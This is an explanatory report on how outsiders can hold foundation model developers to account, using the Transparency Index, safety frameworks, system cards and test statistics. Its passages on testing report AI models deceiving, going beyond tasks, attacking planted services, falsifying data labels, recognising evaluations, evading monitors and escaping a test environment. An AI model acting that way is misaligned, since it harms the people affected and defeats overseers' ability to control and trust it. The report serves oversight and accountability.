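# Public accountability and transparency of foundation model developers: what regulators, researchers and users can ask for, and how disclosure can be required

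## What does it mean to hold an AI developer to public account?

Public accountability means making AI developers explain their conduct to outsiders who can question the explanation, judge it and attach consequences to it. Developers, which European Union (EU) law calls "providers", are the companies that train and release foundation models. Foundation models, or "general-purpose AI models" in EU law, are large AI models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. The most capable are called frontier models, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers).

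A developer knows far more about its model than anyone who has to judge it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, that frontier labs hold "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Outsiders can discover some of this information by using the model, but they can't learn about the company's internal tests on models that never go on sale.

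OpenAI, for example, had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that internal tests had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception, along with a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back for directions. According to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), the worry was whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report its own actions accurately. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it earlier that day. The public learned that the model had fallen short and roughly why. Checking that judgment would require knowing which tests OpenAI ran, how often the model deceived, and what threshold the company had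 set.

Outsiders sometimes cannot even name the model they want to ask about. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that an unreleased OpenAI model had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, OpenAI had deactivated the model and never publicly named it.

Developers put most of what they choose to disclose about risk in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, which sets out in advance how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company tests each model against them and applies stricter precautions to a model that reaches one. In August 2026 OpenAI ran such tests on a model then in preparation and concluded that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing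 cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. On September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that reaching the Critical level meant the model could, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without human direction. The framework did affect what OpenAI did, but OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the internal tests and decided what followed from the results.

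The other document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse), on false statements, on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, and on how well people can monitor its reasoning. The coverage is uneven, since the chapter on the model's data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, while the part on whether the model can evade monitors runs to about twelve pages.

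### Accountability as a relation

Calling a company accountable just because it has published enough of this information uses the word loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, criticised such usage, writing that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His own definition, developed for the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), is narrow enough to test cases against.

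Public accountability involves an actor, here the AI developer, whose conduct is at issue, and a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and then pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, which range from fines and court orders to loss of reputation.

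Scholars disagree about whether that last element belongs in the definition. Some hold that reporting, debate and a judgement are enough. Bovens disagrees, because for him the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". He prefers the softer word "consequences", since an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still be very effective in getting a wrong put right. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Audit offices, for example, expose waste, and parliaments then act on what they find. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relation into much the same steps, and quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen on the need to build the capability to sanction before using it.

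A developer that publishes a system card informs people about its conduct and in places justifies it. Under this definition, that is only the first step, and perhaps only part of that step, because Bovens requires an explanation directed at a specific forum and explicitly excludes "the provision of information or instructions to the general public". A reader who finds a gap in the card can write to the company, which is free not to answer. No one in particular has the job of judging whether the tests were good enough.

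If publication is voluntary, a company also has no obligation to disclose and can stop. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of how much developers make public, provides a small example. The developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the more open companies in the index.

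The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes somewhat closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. A newspaper was the forum, OpenAI gave an explanation, and bad publicity was a possible consequence. But the newspaper had no power to make the company hand over the test results, so OpenAI could keep its explanation as short as it liked.

Bovens's theory is about public officials, and part of it does not fit private companies. He values accountability partly because it lets voters control the people to whom they have delegated power, and nobody elected an AI developer. I think his definition of accountability still applies to developers, because his own examples show that a court can call somebody to account without having delegated anything to them.

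### Who receives a disclosure

The usefulness of disclosure depends a good deal on who receives it. Bovens describes "the problem of many eyes", in which different forums want different information and judge by different criteria. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Disclosures about foundation models have four audiences worth separating.

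The general public includes the models' users, journalists, academics and campaign groups. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often put this audience ahead of others, because its members are often the first to identify a technology's harms, especially when governments have few resources to look for them. They can compare a company's statements with their own experience, spot contradictions between its documents, and object publicly. A member of the public acting alone can do little more than complain or stop using the product, and stopping does not protect them from its effects on society.

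Unlike the public, a regulator can demand an answer where the law gives it that power, and ask for penalties if the answer is false. It can also read material that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Governments can also use the information when they buy AI systems, and they need to know what developers already do before they write new rules. But if developers tell only the regulator, everyone else must trust it to read carefully and act. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* raises a related objection about automated decisions in criminal law enforcement. It argues that technical methods of making algorithms transparent are essential but do not replace transparency law, which aims to let citizens take part in democratic decisions.

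Business customers build their own products on a developer's model and inherit its weaknesses, so they need to know which safeguards come with the model and which they must add. They can press for this information by writing requirements into a contract or switching to another developer. This may be why companies that sell mainly to other businesses tend to disclose more. The three highest scorers among the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed all sold mainly to businesses, though with so few companies it is hard to separate the effect of customers from other differences. Business customers also have less reason to ask about risks to strangers than about risks to their own products.

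Vetted researchers get access that a developer would not give to everyone, and they can achieve a lot with it in a short time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the organisation, which studies biological risks, access to the model on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before release. Some versions had protective layers switched off so that the testers could examine the remaining layers separately. With the outer filters disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was limited to one layer.

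Here, questions led to a correction, so the developer learned from a mistake, which is one of the purposes Bovens gives for accountability. The process does less to control power, another of those purposes, because such testing depends on access that the developer grants.

### Seeing a system and governing it

All of this assumes that information helps, but Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute how far it does. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), they describe ten limits of transparency as an ideal and argue against the belief that anyone who can see inside a system can therefore understand and govern it.

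Several of the ten limitations apply closely to AI developers. Exposure changes nothing if the company can withstand the embarrassment, or if no institution is ready to use what comes out. An organisation can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find, as when somebody answers a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. Even full access may not bring understanding. Ananny and Crawford cite image-recognition systems whose own engineers could inspect every part but could not say precisely where an error arose. Systems also change, so a disclosure describes a system only at one point in time. In the SecureBio tests, for example, a report on the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have misdescribed the version that followed within weeks. OpenAI attaches a change log to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which at least gives readers a place to look for revisions.

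The usual reply is that disclosure is necessary for questioning but cannot replace it. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an instrumental goal, a foundation for accountability that often needs separate verification before it delivers the benefit. Their history of the energy industry supports both points. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly presented climate projections as uncertain. Academics had independently reached similar projections, so the science was not secret, but outsiders needed the internal findings to show that the company's statements contradicted its own research.

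The critique seems strongest when the aim is to explain why a neural network produced a certain answer, which publishing its code and data may well fail to do. But accountability in Bovens's sense concerns conduct, and many questions about conduct can be answered without a theory of the network, such as whether the company ran the test it had promised, what the result was, and who decided to release the model anyway. Ananny and Crawford hold a similar position, since they propose looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the code, instead of only inside it. Their objection about power still applies, because a developer can answer all of these questions badly and carry on unless somebody is able to act on the answers.

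Asking developers for information can also lead them to publish more. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked developers to report on a fixed list of 100 indicators. Although the researchers had no legal power over them, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. The average score fell the following year, but the researchers had also revised the indicators.

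### The public bodies that ask

A handful of public bodies act as forums for developers, with very different powers:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under EU law.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, a category that state law defines narrowly.
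- California's attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can take developers to court for breaking its law on frontier models.
- The US Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy, and can investigate AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, tests models and works with developers on standards.
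- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models. OpenAI lists its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra's alignment and of how well people can monitor the model.

The two testing institutes, which are not regulators, resemble the audit offices that Bovens describes. These offices can rarely enforce anything themselves, and their influence comes from reporting to a minister or parliament that can. Bovens calls this "diagonal" accountability.

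## What do developers disclose, and what do they keep back?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics from Stanford and other American universities, is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have kept up over several years. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (October 2023) presented the first edition, which covered ten companies, and two more editions have followed. Each edition asks 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company publicly discloses about itself and its main model. A company earns one point for each sufficient answer.

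In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the "upstream" resources that go into a model, such as data, computation, energy and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 36 cover what happens "downstream", once people are using the model.

One indicator, for example, covers how much data the company used to build the model. To get the point in 2024, a company had to give a number in a suitable unit, correct to one significant figure. IBM answered "2.5 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one) and got the point, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024). AI21 Labs also gave a figure that year, 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave none for its newer model and did not get the point.

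A company can also earn a point by explaining that it has nothing to disclose, or why it can't disclose something. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point on the use of customers' data in training because IBM stated that it does not train its Granite models on prompts from watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. Since 2025 the team has also given the point to a company that says it lacks the information and names whoever holds it. It usually does the same when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the company is clear about the contract.

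For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 indicators, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six others that it thought too important to leave out, using an AI agent to help search the companies' websites, technical papers and filings. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4 percent of them, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its provisional scores. Wan and colleagues report that companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers each at this stage and gained almost 10 points on average.

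### What the scores show

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest that any company has achieved, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
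| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |

The scores of Meta and the French developer Mistral fell furthest. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful content the company tried to prevent. Meta published no such report for Llama 4, and it lost points in all three areas. Mistral stopped disclosing anything about its upstream resources. The Mistral model being assessed also changed, from Mistral 7B in 2024, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download, to Medium 3 in 2025, whose weights Mistral does not release.

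Companies withhold more about their training data than about anything else. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone else could reproduce it. The average company earned 15 percent of the points on these indicators, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

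The average score on computation was 26 percent. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, said how much computation their final training run took. This gap is awkward because laws usually identify frontier models by that number. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most computation to train. IBM and Writer were also the only companies to state what their models had cost. IBM put the total for one Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million. Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training.

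Once a model is on sale, its developer is often the only party that could know how many people use it and what for. Companies earned 25 percent of the points on usage data and 29 percent on the model's impact, and none gave detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. Anthropic, which published an analysis of a million consumer conversations, did better than most of its direct competitors. IBM and Writer said that their business customers hold some of this information and don't pass it on.

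Developers also publish more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 released results from tests of their model's abilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Eight listed the safeguards they had added after the main training, and three of those reported how well the safeguards worked. Outsiders can seldom repeat these tests, because only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts for their ability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which makes it hard to know whether a good result reflects ability or memorized answers.

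Developers have fairly obvious motives for secrecy. They are fighting copyright lawsuits over training data, they regard computing power as a competitive advantage, and a published list of risks could help somebody sue them. Google declined to give its computation figures, arguing that competitors or attackers could combine them with details of the model's design and data to work out its methods. Anthropic was less specific, repeating one sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 indicators.

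IBM faces some of the same pressures and still earned every upstream point. Heiko Ludwig, an IBM researcher, says in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* that the company's pitch to customers has always been "Here is how the sausage is made". IBM's example shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But a company whose model cost about $10 million probably has fewer secrets worth stealing than one at the frontier, so the example doesn't show how much the same openness would harm OpenAI or Google.

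### How far to trust the index

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much more secretive companies became, partly because the team rewrote most of the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the team produced the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging older ones. It deliberately made some harder. Previously, a company could earn a point for capabilities with a description as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

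The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged less than 22 points, which pulled the overall average down. The average for the nine companies in the table fell from 55 to 49, a drop of about 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Seven of the nine scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer offset much of their decline.

Individual answers are better evidence of growing secrecy. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta had previously said it used 16,000 chips for training, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the company warns, suspends and bans people who break its usage rules, but the card for its later o3 model has very little on the subject. In such cases the old information usually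 remains public, but the company has not published the equivalent for the new model. Over time, this has much the same effect as withdrawing the old information.

A second problem with the scores is that they depend on whether a company wrote its own report. The seven companies that did so in 2025 averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. This is partly because a company can report facts that outsiders could not have found, such as an organisation chart. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. The companies with their own reports still did better, by 4.6 points to 3.5, but the gap was much smaller than on the index as a whole. Both explanations are therefore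 probably partly right. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably accounts for some of its fall. Anthropic also stopped writing one and lost only 5 points, but its staff spent a lot of time answering the team's questions about the provisional scores.

The effect of asking is clearest in the 2024 edition, the first for which companies wrote reports. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha, this new information accounted for roughly half of their points. Much of it concerned the computation used in training, the enforcement of usage rules, and the people whom companies pay to produce training data (several companies clarified that they use no such workers). So a large part of the rise from 37 to 58 happened because academics sent the companies a questionnaire.

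Companies can ignore a questionnaire, and more of them now do. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share that agreed to write a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company that declined said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

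Even a perfect score would not show that a model is safe, because a company earns the point for publishing its risk tests however bad the results are. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing an organisation chart earns as many points as disclosing an evaluation of the model's risks. The index relies on companies' own statements and does not establish whether they are true. The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, which the team disclosed and said had no effect on the scores.

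The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest. It covers flagship models, such as Claude 4 and o3, that the companies and the team chose in May 2025. Several generations of models have since replaced them. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

### Promises to publish

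Much of what developers now publish about severe risks began as a voluntary promise to a government. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had visibly done to keep one early set of promises, the companies' eight commitments to the White House in 2023. The average score was 54 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent. Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies got zero.

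A zero here may mean that a company neglected its security, or that it has good security and has told nobody. The transparency index later included a similar question, and eight of its 13 companies described what they do to prevent theft. Some had not said so publicly before, so at least part of the poor showing on weight security came from companies not disclosing what they did.

The best-known set of promises came out of a summit in Seoul. The UK government published it on May 21, 2024, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to adopt policies, now known as safety frameworks, for evaluating severe risks from their frontier models and setting "red lines" that the risks should not cross. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to produce these frameworks. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI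 Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies by August 2025.

Publishing a policy fulfils only part of the commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker when the deadline arrived. It judged that ten had fallen short, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, and gave the highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. It did credit many of the published policies with addressing the risks that experts worry about most, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. These grades are one organisation's opinion as of February 2025, and Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks.

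The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey it sent them, and organised the evidence under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

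Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Anthropic first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies look considerably better at sharing information than at planning convincingly for the worst risks. In information sharing, the area closest to what the transparency index measures, the best grade was a B+. In "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's, the best grade was a D+, according to the Future of Life Institute.

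The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a red line. Some had made the pledge depend on what their competitors do. A company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, but the condition means that readers can no longer tell from the framework what the company will do when a model reaches the line. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who has authority to decide. Mistral still needed to publish a full framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

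These grades rest on judgement much more than the transparency index does. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't reconstruct why a company got a C instead of a B. Several panel members, such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are prominent critics of the industry who think the danger is extreme, and a panel with a calmer view of the risks might have graded more generously. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

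## How can disclosed information be turned into better questions?

If someone asks a developer whether its model is safe, the company can answer with almost anything. It has less room when the question quotes a promise the company made, names the report where the result ought to appear, and asks why it isn't there. Outsiders can write such questions without inside information, because developers publish much of the raw material themselves. The work takes five steps:

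1. Find what the company promised. A developer may have more than one safety framework, so start with the one that has legal force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, is not the document the company relies on under SB 53, California's law on frontier models. That is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out in May 2026. Copy the exact wording with its date, and note how firm it is. OpenAI writes there that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, which is a commitment. It also writes that it "may" consult outside experts, which is not.

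2. Find what the company reported for this model, and check that the report covers the version people are using. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, describes an update to Google's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026. It scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had managed 31.1. Google first pointed to its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then added that it had run more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had been on that new model all along.

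3. List what is missing or has changed. OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card, where OpenAI records that it corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded, "to reduce confusion". Anyone with the earlier copy can ask what was confusing about it.

4. Ask which decision rested on the evidence. Astra's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. OpenAI released Astra anyway, because other tests showed that it respected restrictions better. The company adds that it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. What is the limit, and who decides that a model has reached it?

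5. Ask for a named record by a date. A company can politely decline a request for "more information", but it has to give some reason for withholding a document that it has itself mentioned. OpenAI mentions an internal Safeguards Report, which informed its leaders' decision to launch Astra, and describes the published section on safeguards as a summary of it. A request could ask for the parts of that report that would not help an attacker, within 21 days.

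Comparing a developer's promise with the result sometimes suggests the next question. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The next question is where in its framework xAI had written that exception.

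### What to ask about a test result

The fewer trials a test has, the more likely it is to miss a rare failure, as the worked example below explains. The choice of trials can matter just as much. OpenAI's system card summarises tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as slipping harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

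OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted two vulnerable services nearby, outside the task, to see whether they would cheat by attacking them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. A reader could therefore see a failure rate of 12 percent, 0.4 percent or zero for the same model, depending on which test the company listed first. It helps to ask who wrote the test cases, whether they wrote them before or after training, and which cases they left out. OpenAI answers part of this by stating that it developed the planted-service test after the attack on Hugging Face and did not build training exercises to match it.

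Testers often receive an unfinished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a "near-final" Astra for three days. A careful reader would therefore ask for the identifiers of the tested and released versions and a list of what changed between them. Comparisons with older models need the same check, because OpenAI warns that its figures for them may come from later versions than those it first launched.

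Developers can test a model with its safeguards on or off, and the two tests measure different things. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the main model alone, without the filters that surround it in the product, which shows what happens if the filters fail. Testing with all safeguards on is closer to what customers will use, but a good filter can hide a weak model. A comparison between two companies is of little use if only one tested with its filters on.

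Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, and developers now leave much of this to other AI models. OpenAI found that the public grader for one test of how well models find software flaws could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to check the grader's work. Useful follow-up questions are how many answers a person also graded, how often the person disagreed with the AI grader, and whether the errors were mostly in one direction.

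The last thing to check is overlap between the training data and the test. No company in the index by Wan and colleagues adequately disclosed this overlap. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warns that past exposure may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in using a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

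Answers can leak in smaller ways too. In a biology test, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins without telling them that only one would bind to its target. Some unfinished versions inferred this from a setting in the test software containing "single_true".

Another useful question is whether the model could tell that it was being tested, as models often can. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

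### A worked example

Suppose a developer's system card reports that its model never helped with a cyberattack in 300 independent trials. A model that occasionally fails could produce the same result, so a reader needs to know how high the failure rate could plausibly be given no failures in 300 trials.

A model with a true failure rate of *p* passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, and 300 independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1 percent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, so a model that fails once in every hundred requests would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

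Higher failure rates make a perfect score even less likely. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of a perfect score falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.99 percent. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of trials, here 3/300, or 1 percent. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

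The bound is an upper limit on the model's failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate close to 1 percent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million such requests. At a 1 percent failure rate, an attacker who makes ten independent tries has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. With a hundred tries, the chance is about 63 percent.

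Longer tests bring these numbers down, but only in proportion to the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million requests | Chance that ten tries succeed, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 9.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.1% |

A reader of the table can ask the developer what failure rate it had decided to tolerate, and whether it decided before seeing the result. If the developer would tolerate one failure in 10,000, it needed roughly 30,000 trials without a failure, and 300 could not have shown that the model met that standard. The developer should also say how many requests of this kind it expects in a month, because a 1 percent failure rate has different consequences for a tool with fifty vetted users than for a chatbot with hundreds of millions.

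The upper bound also depends on the trials being independent. The developer may have written 30 requests and run each one ten times. If the model nearly always treats the same request the same way, the test contains only about 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the upper bound rises to roughly 10 percent. So the reader should ask how many different requests there were and how many times the developer ran each one.

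The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader detects only half of the real failures, a test that finds no failures is compatible with a failure rate of about 2 percent instead of 1. The developer can measure the share it detects by planting known failures among the answers and counting how many the grader flags.

Another useful question is how many times the developer ran the whole test. A model with a failure rate of 1 percent has a 4.9 percent chance of a perfect score in one run of 300 trials. If the developer tested ten successive versions with the same failure rate, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 40 percent. Publishing only that run would be misleading, even though the score was accurate.

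Finally, the developer should report how often attacks succeed within ten or a hundred attempts, because real attackers learn from each refusal, while the calculation above assumes that later attempts are no better than the first. In OpenAI's own tests of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks. If every attempt had the remaining 0.21 percent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time. The testing company Gray Swan, using a different set of attacks, estimated a success rate of 8.5 percent with 15 attempts per scenario. That was a large improvement on 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers would struggle to infer the 8.5 percent rate from the 99.79 percent figure.

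Apollo's tests of Astra show why small samples can miss rare behavior. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent). With only 300 runs, Apollo would have had about a 60 percent chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm that bad data would do, and the model falsified nothing. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015 percent on the falsification rate with those prompts.

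The bound can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Testers often pick requests because earlier models handled them badly, and OpenAI notes that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. A developer that makes this point should be able to say how its test cases differ from real requests and what rate it sees in real use. OpenAI supplies something close to this for Astra, which it ran through 54,218 simulated tasks drawn from its employees' coding work. A monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was therefore about 630 flags per million tasks, which is more informative than a result of zero out of 300.

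### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project compared what OpenAI had promised with what it had published and accused the company of breaking SB 53. That law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and then follow it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI's promise was in its Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts models into risk tiers from one to three and covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

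The Midas Project then looked at what OpenAI published with three releases after May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the system cards assigned a risk tier in any category. The group also found no assessment of loss of control, even though OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

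OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied, and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices line up with particular regulations. OpenAI had described the two documents similarly when it published the newer one.

The reply does not say whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, so the central question remains open. The reply also does not fit easily with the framework, in which OpenAI states that the framework itself, not the Preparedness Framework, is its "Frontier AI Framework" under the California law.

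Still, the complaint is stronger for some categories than for others. For cyberattacks, the missing label makes little practical difference because tier 3 has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. Likewise, tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons closely resembles the High level that OpenAI assigned to the model. But the framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

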